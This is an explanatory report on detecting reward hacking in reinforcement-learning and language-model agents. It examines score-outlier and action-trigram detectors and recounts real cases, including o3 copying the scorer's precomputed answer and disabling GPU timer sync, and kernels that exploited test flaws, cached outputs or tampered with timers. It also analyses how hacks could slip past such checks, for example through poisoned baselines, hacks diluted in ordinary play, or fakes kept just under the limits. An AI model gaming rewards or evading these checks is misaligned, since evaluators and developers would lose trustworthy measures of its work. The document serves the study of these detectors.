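# Detecting exploitation patterns and objective misalignment in reinforcement learning agents: the signals used, the hacks missed and the tests

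## What are the two detectors meant to catch?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever earned it more. Its designers choose a reward to represent what they want, but it rarely does so exactly. Reward hacking occurs when the program earns reward in a way that does not serve the designers' purpose. The reward still rises, so someone who watches only the reward may mistake the hack for progress.

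In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six automatic detectors, one for each kind of reward hacking they distinguish. (RL is reinforcement learning; an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.) This report covers two of them. The exploitation pattern detector flags scores outside the normal range, on the theory that an agent that has found a bug will score impossibly well. The objective misalignment detector flags unusual sequences of actions, since an agent that has strayed from its task should, in theory, behave oddly.

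### A boat that does not finish the race

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course. The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, in this case how to steer. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to end. The *proxy reward* is the reward the agent trains on, which here was the game's score, earned by hitting targets along the route. The *true objective* is what the designers want, which here was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The designers have to measure this objective separately from the proxy reward, if they can measure it at all.

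The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the reward for each step is the difference in value between two positions, so the rewards around a closed loop add up to zero. The targets in CoastRunners gave their full reward on every lap of the lagoon, so circling became the better policy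 for an agent trained on the score.

A hack need not score higher than honest play, though. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a small grid version of the boat race and recorded both the reward the agent could see and a hidden reward that tracked the true objective. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile, collected the reward and stepped back. It averaged 9.43 in visible reward and 12.66 in hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drove proper laps and averaged 24.07 and 48.42. Because the loop earned less than proper laps even in visible reward, a detector that looks only for unusually high scores would miss it.

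### Two formal definitions

The phrase "in a way that does not serve the true objective" is vague, and there have been two main attempts to define it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Formally, there must be policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each function.

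*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

The boat plausibly meets both definitions. Circling scores higher than an ordinary lap but is worse under the true objective, and an agent that keeps circling does worse in the race than the people whose play made the score look like a sensible measure. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable in their sense, so their definition is useful as a warning to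 designers but not for judging a particular agent. Laidlaw and colleagues find the notion too restrictive for this reason, and define reward hacking in a way that can be applied to a particular trained policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and the optimised cars block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway can go faster. Commute times for the cars on the ramp become arbitrarily long, and the true reward falls far below what human drivers achieve.

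To reach that verdict, however, somebody has to know the true reward. Detectors are of most interest where nobody does.

### Six categories and their signals

Shihab and colleagues first posted the paper behind the two detectors on 8 July 2025, as a study of reward hacking in reinforcement learning alone. The Alan Turing Institute's web page on the technique, *Reward Hacking Detection*, still lists it under its original title, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. On 4 January 2026 they replaced it with a version that has a new title and centres on the Evaluator Stress Test, which alters either the form or the content of an output and checks which change affects the score. The peer-reviewed version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the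 Association for Computational Linguistics, with the six original detectors in an appendix. Both the old and new abstracts report the same headline results for reinforcement learning, 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. Shihab and colleagues first attributed these results to the detection framework for the six categories, but in the new abstract they attribute them to the Evaluator Stress Test.

The categories themselves survived the rewriting:

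| Category | What the agent does | Signal the detector reads |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Satisfies the letter of the reward and violates its intent | Ratio of proxy reward to true objective |
| Reward tampering | Manipulates the reward or its computation | Statistics of the reward stream, such as sudden jumps |
| Proxy optimisation | Pursues a measure that tracks the true objective poorly | Correlation between proxy reward and true objective |
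| Objective misalignment | Deviates systematically from the intended behaviour | Sequences of three consecutive actions |
| Exploitation patterns | Uses bugs or edge cases of the environment systematically | The episode's score, against the normal range |
| Wireheading | Tries to modify its own reward processing or perception | Checksums and system calls around the reward code |

The detectors for specification gaming and proxy optimisation take the true objective as an input, so they suit test environments whose builders have written that objective as a formula but are much less useful elsewhere. The detectors for exploitation patterns and objective misalignment need only scores and actions, which a training run can routinely record, so they are easy to run and widely applicable. However, they detect departures from normal, and someone still has to decide whether a given departure is a hack.

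Some of the six kinds are much more common than others. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes for Akter and colleagues and judged 21.3% to be hacks. Specification gaming made up 39.8% of the hacks, proxy optimisation 31.2% and objective misalignment 18.7%. If each hack has only one label, exploitation patterns, tampering and wireheading together made up the remaining 10% or so.

### Exploitation patterns

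An agent shows an exploitation pattern when it repeatedly uses a bug or edge case in its environment to gain reward. Akter and colleagues give two indicators, "impossible performance scores" and "environment-specific anomalies". Their examples are glitches in a physics simulation and exploits at the boundaries of an environment. They rate the severity from medium to critical.

One of their test cases is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which agents learned to exploit the simulated physics to reach positions or speeds that the game should not have allowed. Skalse and colleagues mention another case, from HalfCheetah, a standard task with a simulated running robot. An agent discovered a way of cartwheeling that outdid earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

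The detector compares each new score with earlier ones and flags it if it lies far enough away from them (the next section gives the exact rule). It has no model of what the environment permits, so it can't establish that a score is "impossible". Either a glitch or a real breakthrough can produce a flagged score.

### Objective misalignment

Akter and colleagues define objective misalignment as systematic deviation from intended behavioural patterns. Their indicators are "unusual action sequences", behavioural anomalies and disagreement among experts. Their examples are a navigation agent that takes inefficient paths and a game agent that ignores the game's objectives. They rate the severity of objective misalignment from low to medium.

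The first example does not fit well in a list of reward hacks. An agent that wanders on its way to the goal usually gains no proxy reward by wandering. It may simply have learned badly, in which case it has not hacked anything in the ordinary sense of gaining reward by the wrong route. The experts who labelled the episodes evidently found objective misalignment hard to judge. Their agreement on it, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.756, the lowest of the six categories, compared with 0.902 for wireheading. Akter and colleagues attribute this to the need to judge what the designer intended. The Alan Turing Institute lists the same problem among the limits of the whole technique, because clever problem-solving is hard to tell from gaming without a deep understanding of the task.

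Unusual behaviour can also be what the designers hoped for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo made in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was so unconventional that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Akter and colleagues report a case from their own data, in which a HalfCheetah agent tried running backwards early in training and the objective misalignment detector flagged it. Trying this eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency, and they count the flag as a false alarm.

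Objective misalignment is a label for behaviour here, although much writing on AI safety uses "misaligned" to mean that an agent has the wrong goal. A flag means that the agent's actions were unusual and does not establish what its goal was. The goal would also be hard to infer from those actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a policy cannot be uniquely split into a goal and a way of planning for that goal. The circling boat could be collecting targets skilfully or trying to race and steering terribly, and both descriptions fit everything it does. Watching the agent in more environments does not resolve the ambiguity, nor does preferring the simpler explanation, so an observer has to add assumptions about how the agent reasons.

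Çağatan and Zhao found an example of this problem in one of their grid tasks. An agent may run into a tile that shuts it down, and the hidden reward is high if the agent does not resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### One behaviour, several labels

The categories overlap considerably, as the boat example shows. Akter and colleagues classify it as specification gaming, but it would also fit proxy optimisation, because in the lagoon the score no longer tracks progress in the race. It matches one of their examples of objective misalignment, the game agent that ignores objectives. One could even call it an exploitation pattern, since the agent repeatedly uses targets that reappear in a closed lagoon, which is an edge case of the game.

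The categories also overlap in the paper's own tests. The paper lists an agent that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing as specification gaming, but the objective misalignment detector flagged it because of the abnormal number of pause actions. A review of 50 episodes that only one or two of the six detectors had flagged found that 44% combined several types, for instance specification gaming that depended on an edge case in the environment.

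Other researchers define the categories differently. Dharna and colleagues separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, but describe their categories as "somewhat overlapping". Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for language models, lists five forms of reward hacking. It classifies modifying a test as "evaluation gaming" and overwriting the grading function as "reward tampering", though the two are hard to tell apart when the test does the grading.

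The signal a detector uses is a better guide to what it will catch than its name. Neither detector discussed here will catch a hack that leaves scores ordinary and actions familiar, whatever category an expert would put it in.

### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each episode a number and raises a flag when the number passes a threshold. Suppose that a detector checks 1,000 episodes, of which 100 are hacks (the counts are invented):

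| | Hacks | Legitimate episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged episodes that are real hacks (80 of 120, or 67%). *Recall* is the share of real hacks that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate episodes that the detector flags (40 of 900, or 4.4%).

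Precision depends heavily on how common hacks are. If only 10 episodes in 1,000 are hacks, the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, catches 8 of them and raises about 44 false alarms, so precision drops to 15%. A precision figure from a data set in which a fifth of the episodes are hacks therefore does not apply to a system that rarely hacks.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a measure that does not depend on the threshold is also useful. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random hack higher than a random legitimate episode. If two hacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate episodes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Akter and colleagues report 0.785 for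 exploitation patterns and 0.798 for objective misalignment, so the legitimate episode scores higher in roughly one pair out of five.

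## How does a detector recognise an impossible score?

The exploitation pattern detector uses one number per episode, the *return*, which is the total reward the agent collected. It compares each return with those in a *baseline*, a set of episodes that represent normal play, and flags any that lie too far from the rest. The detector has no other way to judge whether a score is possible, so its accuracy depends heavily on which episodes go into the baseline and how it measures distance.

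### Two rules for one number

Suppose that an agent's normal returns are 90, 94, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 106 and 110 (the numbers are invented). A detector could flag any return above the mean plus three standard deviations, which is about 117 here. If one hacked episode with a return of 400 is included in the baseline, the mean rises from 100 to 130 and the standard deviation from about 6 to about 90. The limit is then just above 400, so the detector will miss every later hack of the same size.

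Shihab and colleagues avoid this problem by using medians and quartiles, which a single extreme value barely moves. They give two rules:

- **The MAD band.** The median is the middle value of the sorted returns, here 100. The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median of the returns' distances from that value. The distances here are 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, so the MAD is 3. The band is the median ± 3 × MAD, or 91 to 109.
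- **The quartile limits.** The lower quartile, Q1, is the value a quarter of the way up the sorted returns, and the upper quartile, Q3, is the value three quarters of the way up. Here they are 97 and 103. The gap between them is the *interquartile range* (IQR), which is 6. The rule flags returns above Q3 + 3 × IQR or below Q1 − 3 × IQR, so the limits are 79 and 121.

Three hacks with different returns would fare as follows:

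| Return of the hacked episode | MAD band (91 to 109) | Quartile limits (79 to 121) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Outside | Outside |
| 115 | Outside | Inside |
| 108 | Inside | Inside |

The hack that returns 108 is out of reach for any limit on the score, because an honest episode returned 110.

Whether the detector flags the hack that returns 115 depends on how its two rules combine. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes how the six detectors vote together, but neither version of the paper explains how the rules combine within this detector. The paper uses the word "flagged" only for the quartile limits, so those may decide alone, with the MAD band serving some other purpose. Alternatively, a return may have to break both rules, or breaking either may be enough. If either is enough, the detector also flags the 90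 and the 110 in its own baseline.

The choice of rule greatly affects the number of false alarms. If honest returns followed a bell curve, about 4.3% of them would fall outside the MAD band, but only about one in 400,000 would fall outside the quartile limits. Over 15,247 honest episodes, the size of the full data set that Shihab and colleagues collected, the MAD band would raise roughly 650 false alarms and the quartile limits almost certainly none. Statisticians often multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation of a bell curve. This would widen the band in the example to about 87 to 113 and cut the false alarm rate to about 0.3%, but Shihab and colleagues mention no such factor. Game scores often don't follow a bell curve, so these rates are only a rough guide to how much the rules differ.

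Both rules also have a lower limit, which is odd for a detector of exploits, since an exploit should raise the reward. An unusually low return is more likely to come from an agent that crashed or got stuck. It could also come from a failed attempt at a hack, but the score alone can't distinguish the two.

### When the baseline contains hacks

Now suppose the baseline contains the nine honest episodes and four hacked ones, each with a return of 400. The sorted list has 13 values, and Q3 is the tenth, which is 400. Q1 is 99, so the IQR is 301 and the upper limit rises to 400 + 3 × 301 = 1,303. The quartile rule no longer flags a return of 400, or even 1,200. The median has moved only from 100 to 103 and the MAD from 3 to 7, so the MAD band is now 82 to 124 and still excludes the hacks.

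The difference comes from where each statistic sits in the sorted list. If all the hacks score above the honest episodes, they are at the top of the list. A quarter of the values lie above Q3, so once hacks make up about a quarter of the baseline, Q3 is a hacked score or an average of hacked and honest ones. The IQR then measures the distance between honest and hacked scores, and the rule multiplies this distance by three. In the example, the upper limit is 138 with two hacks among 11 episodes. Adding a third hack brings the share to exactly 25% and raises the limit to about 435.

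The median stays among the honest returns as long as hacks make up less than half of the episodes. With eight hacks among 17 episodes (47%), the MAD band is 50 to 170, so the detector still catches a return of 400, though it would now miss one of 160. With ten hacks among 19 (53%), the median is 400 and the MAD is zero, so the band shrinks to the single value 400. The detector then passes every hack at that score and flags every honest episode.

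A hacking rate of a quarter is realistic. Shihab and colleagues' experts judged 28.7% of the Atari episodes to be hacks. The paper also gives rates for 75 pairings of an environment with a training algorithm, and 30 of them exceed 25%, including 17 of the 25 Atari pairings. The highest is 40%, for an algorithm called A3C in an environment built to elicit hacking. No pairing in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, exceeds 20%. Shihab and colleagues do not compare these rates with the breaking points of their rules, but the rates suggest that an unfiltered baseline could disable the quartile limits in many of their Atari experiments and would probably leave the MAD band working in all of them.

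That is something of a worst case, because the 28.7% covers all six kinds of hacking. A hack that earns an ordinary return barely changes the limits, and exploitation patterns in the narrow sense are rare. But the paper does not describe how anyone kept hacks out of this detector's baseline. People could check each baseline episode by hand, but they would have to recognise the hacks without the detector's help.

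### When the agent simply gets better

A clean baseline can come from early in training, before the agent has found anything to exploit. Shihab and colleagues adjust their thresholds using the initial phases of training, and they find that hacking emerges mainly between episodes 200 and 800, so earlier episodes should be fairly clean. But the agent also plays badly in those episodes. If it averages 100 as a beginner and later learns to score 200 without exploits, both rules will flag practically every competent episode. Training is supposed to raise returns beyond their earlier range, so a detector with a fixed baseline will flag legitimate improvement as an exploit.

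The baseline could instead move with the agent by including only recent episodes. Suppose it holds the last nine returns, which have climbed from 60 to 100 in steps of 5. The median is 80 and the MAD is 10, so the band is 50 to 110 and the next return, 105, raises no alarm. This avoids false alarms when an agent improves steadily, but it also misses an agent that perfects an exploit gradually. Shihab and colleagues classify 67% of their cases as gradual, developing over 200 episodes or more, and 24% as sudden.

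A moving baseline also adapts quickly to sudden hacks. If an agent with the nine normal returns starts to score 400 in every episode, the quartile rule flags the first three hacks and then stops, because hacks now make up a third of the window. After five hacks, 400 falls within the MAD band too. A longer window would give people more time to react, but it would also prolong the false alarms after a legitimate breakthrough. Changing the window length can't distinguish a hack from a breakthrough, since the returns are the same in both cases.

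A detector can compare a suspicious score with other evidence, such as the model's results on other benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes how its model Laguna M.1 rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, over a weekend of reinforcement learning. The new score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Staff immediately suspected a hack because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks, and they found one. An exploit worth one or two points would have looked like normal progress for a weekend of training.

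### Limits that do not come from past scores

Some limits follow from the task itself. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the best possible return is 21, and a return of 22 would prove that something had gone wrong even if the baseline contained many hacks. A statistical limit can miss this. If a good agent's quartiles are 18 and 20, the upper quartile limit is 26, so it would not flag a return of 22. Task limits can also apply to measurements other than the score. A designer could work out a simulated robot's top speed from the strength of its motors, and the hide-and-seek exploits that Shihab and colleagues report catching involved impossible positions and speeds.

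The best-developed limits of this kind come from a task that AI agents now do a great deal, writing fast *kernels*. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). Benchmarks run the agent's kernel, check its output against a reference program and reward it for speed. However clever the kernel is, the chip can perform only so many operations per second and move only so much data to and from memory. The shortest possible run time is therefore

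T = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

Engineers call the shortest time in which a chip could complete a task the "speed of light" for that task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel problems, works through an example for Nvidia's H100 chip. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip can perform about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices once and writing the result once takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, and a kernel that appears to finish sooner has almost certainly not done the work. The lab has seen a kernel that does nothing pass because the benchmark reads its output from the memory where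 the reference program has just left the right answer.

Hacks in the baseline can shift a statistical limit but not a hardware limit, which has no baseline. Honest improvement does not trigger a hardware limit, as long as the improvement is physically possible. A hardware limit also works for tasks where honest results vary widely. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) ran the same model 20 times on one kernel. Its solutions used four different algorithms and ranged from half the speed of the reference program to 100 times its speed. Quartile limits fitted to such scores would probably be too wide to be much use.

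But the limit for each task has to be calculated, and the calculation rests on assumptions. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, discuss errors in both directions. Their calculation assumes that the chip can keep all the data it reuses in fast memory. When it can't, the true minimum time is longer than the estimate, and a kernel could cheat and still take longer than the estimated minimum. An estimate based on 32-bit numbers is too long for a kernel that uses 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster, so an honest kernel could beat it. For this reason, Hari and colleagues base their check on 16-bit arithmetic, and they flag a kernel only if it runs in less than 90% of the estimated minimum time. In the Stanford example, that would mean less than about 0.124 milliseconds.

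The count of operations also assumes a particular method. The figure of 2 × 4,096³ is for the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, and Strassen's algorithm of 1969 needs fewer operations. A score that beats the hardware limit can therefore show that a kernel skipped the expected work, but not whether skipping it was wrong. Hari and colleagues describe a KernelBench problem in which the program reduces each row to its largest value and then subtracts the mean of what is left, which is that same value, so the result is always zero. Models frequently noticed this and wrote kernels that output zeros without doing the time-consuming multiplication. Hari and colleagues concede that one could call this a valid optimisation, but it was not the task they meant to set, and they dropped the problem.

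*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel problems from Nvidia, treats a run time below the hardware limit as an "audit signal" that prompts a review of both the kernel and the limit. In its tests, a kernel could be ten times faster than the standard software and still be more than ten times slower than the hardware allows. An agent with such a kernel could fake a further fivefold speed-up without crossing the limit, so this check would miss it.

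### Scores that gave a hack away

Implausibly good results have exposed several real hacks, though usually because a person looked into them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes hacks by OpenAI's model o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR's staff found them by reading runs with unusually high scores. One task asked for a fast kernel, and o3's solution seemed to run almost infinitely fast. The solution searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

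Either the MAD band or a hardware limit would presumably have caught this, but neither would have caught a version that copied the answer and then paused so that it finished only slightly faster than a good honest kernel. METR's results also show that high scores reveal only some hacking attempts. In the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed hacks, METR's staff then read every run and found far more, because many attempts had failed. On one task, o3 eventually tried to hack in every run, so a baseline built from its own runs on that task would have contained no honest examples.

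METR could not use high scores to detect cheating on HCAST, another of its task collections, because many of the tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so a cheat and an honest success both get full marks. It used a language model to read the transcripts instead. To compare the methods, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods caught two of the five hacks found, the language model alone caught another two, and high scores alone revealed one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that each method misses hacks the other would find. Both also raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for people to read.

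Sakana AI, a Japanese company, shows what can happen when nobody checks a startling score before publication. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Outsiders then tested the kernels and could not reproduce the gains, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Its statement, preserved on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, credits a reader called @main_horse with finding the cheat.

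Here the suspicious number was the headline result. A large speedup does not by itself prove cheating, since Budanaz and colleagues found that an honest kernel can be 100 times faster than a slow enough reference program. Comparing the run time with the hardware limit is a better test because it does not depend on how slow the reference was. If the same exploit had produced kernels that appeared 30% faster than PyTorch, people outside the company would have had little reason to rerun them. When Hari and colleagues later used Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels, they reviewed the fastest kernel first for each problem they compared. If it was gaming the benchmark, they moved on to the next fastest until they found one they could accept.

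More recent benchmarks include checks for impossible scores. Budanaz and colleagues automatically flag speeds that the hardware cannot deliver, along with suspicious code, such as code that reads the timer, and then inspect the flagged programs by hand. Only 54 of 10,633 submissions needed inspection. They also relaxed some safeguards to see what those were preventing. When they timed programs repeatedly on the same input, one written by Qwen3.8-27B appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the reference because it had stored its earlier result and returned it. On new inputs it was 20 times faster. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that also achieved implausibly large speed-ups by returning stored outputs, after which the researchers added rules against hacking to every agent's instructions.

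A program that stored only part of its work and appeared 40 times faster, when it was really 20 times faster, would have been much harder to spot. Budanaz and colleagues did find a subtler cheat like this, in which two programs in a CPU test secretly ran their calculations on the GPU. A separate check of which device each program was using caught them. Without it, their speed would have passed for good CPU programming.

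Modest exploits seem to be common. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, after other checks on the programs' code and behaviour. The most common offence, with 259 cases, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back at the end. This makes a kernel faster, but not faster than the chip can run. Another 134 submissions tampered with functions such as the timer. An agent that controls the timer can report any run time, including a believable one.

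## What can a sequence of actions reveal about an agent's objective?

An agent may behave strangely and still earn a believable score. The objective misalignment detector flags an episode if the agent's sequence of actions was too hard to predict from what agents normally do. It does not use the score.

### From counting to perplexity

The method comes from language modelling, where early programs predicted each word from the two before it. Shihab and colleagues apply it to actions. The detector first goes through a set of normal episodes and counts every run of three consecutive actions, or *trigram*. It then estimates the probability of each action given the previous two:

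P(c | a, b) = times that c followed a, b ÷ times that any action followed a, b.

Suppose an agent pressed left twice in a row on 100 occasions. Its next action was left 60 times, right 30 times and fire 10 times, so the estimated probabilities of these actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

To score a new episode, the detector looks up the probability of each action and combines them into the *perplexity*:

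PPL = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁)),

where aᵢ is the i-th action and N is the number of actions. The term −log₂ P measures how surprising an action is, in bits. An action with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit of surprise and an action with probability 0.01 carries about 6.6. The formula takes the average surprise and raises 2 to that power, which gives something like an effective number of choices per step. If every action had probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the agent had tossed a coin each time. If every action was certain, it is 1.

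The detector flags an episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes. If the perplexities of normal episodes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of those episodes would be flagged. The figure would be 6.7% with a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2, and 0.6% with 2.5. Shihab and colleagues tried multipliers across this range and found that the F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall, changed by up to 0.06. None of the other four settings they varied had a larger effect.

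Hacks in the baseline data do more damage to a detector that counts action trigrams than to a limit on scores. They shift the threshold in both cases, but they also add their own trigrams to the detector's counts, which makes the same hack look less unusual the next time it occurs.

### Three episodes

Suppose that normal episodes have a mean perplexity of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold is 2.2. Three invented episodes of 1,000 steps would score as follows:

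| Episode | Probability of its actions | Perplexity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play with a short hack | 0.5 for 990 steps, 0.01 for 10 steps | 2.08 | No |
| A loop of common actions | 0.9 throughout | 1.11 | No |
| Rare actions from start to finish | 0.1 throughout | 10 | Yes |

In the first episode, the ten hacking steps are extremely unusual, but they raise the average surprise only from 1 bit to 1.056. The agent would need 25 such steps to cross the threshold. In a 100-step episode, the same ten steps would have raised the perplexity to almost 3, so whether the detector catches a hack depends heavily on how much ordinary play surrounds it.

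Scoring short stretches separately would help. In a 50-step window that contains the whole hack, the perplexity is about 4.4. But a 1,000-step episode has 20 windows of that length, and if each independently has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, about 37% of honest episodes will produce at least one. Shihab and colleagues describe sliding windows for two of their other detectors but not for this one.

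The loop is a worse problem, because repetition makes an episode look more normal than normal play does. The detector has only an upper threshold, so it never flags an episode for being too predictable. A lower limit of 1.8 would catch this loop, but it would also flag many agents that had simply become good at the task, since agents usually become more predictable as they improve. A loop can also hide rare actions. If an agent spends 900 steps in the loop and 100 steps on actions with probability 0.01, its perplexity is 1.74, which is still below the normal mean. A loop escapes detection this way only if its actions were common in the baseline. The detector did flag the agent that paused Tetris forever, presumably because pausing was rare in the baseline.

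The third episode is easy to flag but hard to interpret, because a perplexity of 10 could come from an agent that exploits a bug, has found a better technique, or has learned nothing and presses buttons at random.

### Sequences that the baseline does not contain

In the example above, the agent never jumped after pressing left twice, so the estimated probability of a jump there is zero. A single jump at that point would have infinite surprise and make the perplexity of the whole episode infinite. To avoid this, the detector has to give unseen sequences a nonzero probability, which language modellers call smoothing. Shihab and colleagues do not say how they smooth, and the choice of method can decide whether the detector catches a hack.

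Suppose the short hack's ten actions never occurred in the baseline. If the detector gives each a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 2.08 and the detector misses the hack. If it gives each a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is 2.28 and the detector flags the episode. It would then also flag an agent that wasn't hacking but produced ten new sequences, perhaps because it had reached a new level of the game.

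One simple remedy, add-one smoothing, adds one to the count of every possible trigram. If the game has four actions, a jump after two lefts now has a probability of 1/104, or 6.7 bits of surprise. But if the two preceding actions had never occurred together, all four next actions have a probability of 1/4, or only 2 bits. Ten steps of this new behaviour would bring the perplexity to only 2.01. The detector would therefore rate one odd move in a familiar situation as much more surprising than a move in a situation it has no data on.

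### Actions without their circumstances

A trigram records three consecutive actions but not the agent's position or observations. The detector therefore gives steering left the same score on a left-hand bend, where it is sensible, as on a bridge, where it is disastrous. Similarly, an agent steering a boat in circles around a lagoon may take much the same actions as one following a long curve.

Trigram perplexity reflects the order of actions only within three-step windows. Two episodes that contain the same trigrams equally often get the same perplexity, even if one agent completes the task and the other performs its parts in a useless order. Longer sequences would capture more of the structure, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. An Atari game can have up to 18 actions, which makes 5,832 possible trigrams and about 3.6 trillion possible sequences of ten.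 Almost none of the longer sequences would appear in the baseline, so the detector would depend on smoothing to estimate nearly all of their probabilities.

Continuous actions make counting even harder. The simulated robot in HalfCheetah has six joints, and at each step the agent chooses a force for each one from a continuous range. Exact values almost never repeat, so the detector would have to sort them into bins. With five bins per joint, there are 15,625 possible actions and 3.8 trillion possible trigrams. With two bins per joint, there are only 262,144 possible trigrams, but a gentle push and a violent one may count as the same action.

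In the first version of their paper, Shihab and colleagues say they used n-gram entropy for discrete actions and trajectory smoothness for continuous control. They give no formula for smoothness and do not explain how it fits with the perplexity rule. Smoothness is also a different property, since an agent can move smoothly towards the wrong place. It is therefore unclear what the detector measures in the four MuJoCo tasks among their 15 environments.

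### Unusual actions, acceptable objective

The HalfCheetah agent whose backward running later saved energy was working on one of those four tasks. The detector correctly identified its actions as unusual. However, Shihab and colleagues list energy efficiency as part of the true objective for the MuJoCo tasks, so by their own measure the behaviour helped the agent do what they wanted.

Nobody could have known from the flagged episode that running backward would help later, because the episode showed only a robot running the wrong way. If the training system had automatically penalised flagged behaviour, it might have prevented the improvement. But this is a single case, and Shihab and colleagues do not explain how they traced the later gain to the early backward running.

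They report that useful exploration was the most common cause of the false alarms they examined, and they suggest using different thresholds early and late in training. A looser threshold at the start might miss few additional hacks, because most hacks in their data emerged after episode 200. But agents keep exploring after that point, so the change would remove only some of the false alarms.

### Ordinary actions, wrong objective

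An agent with the wrong objective can still behave normally, so a detector that looks for strange behaviour can miss it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is for reaching a coin, which was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

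Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it has a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. This is not reward hacking, because the reward for the coin matched what the designers wanted and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels.

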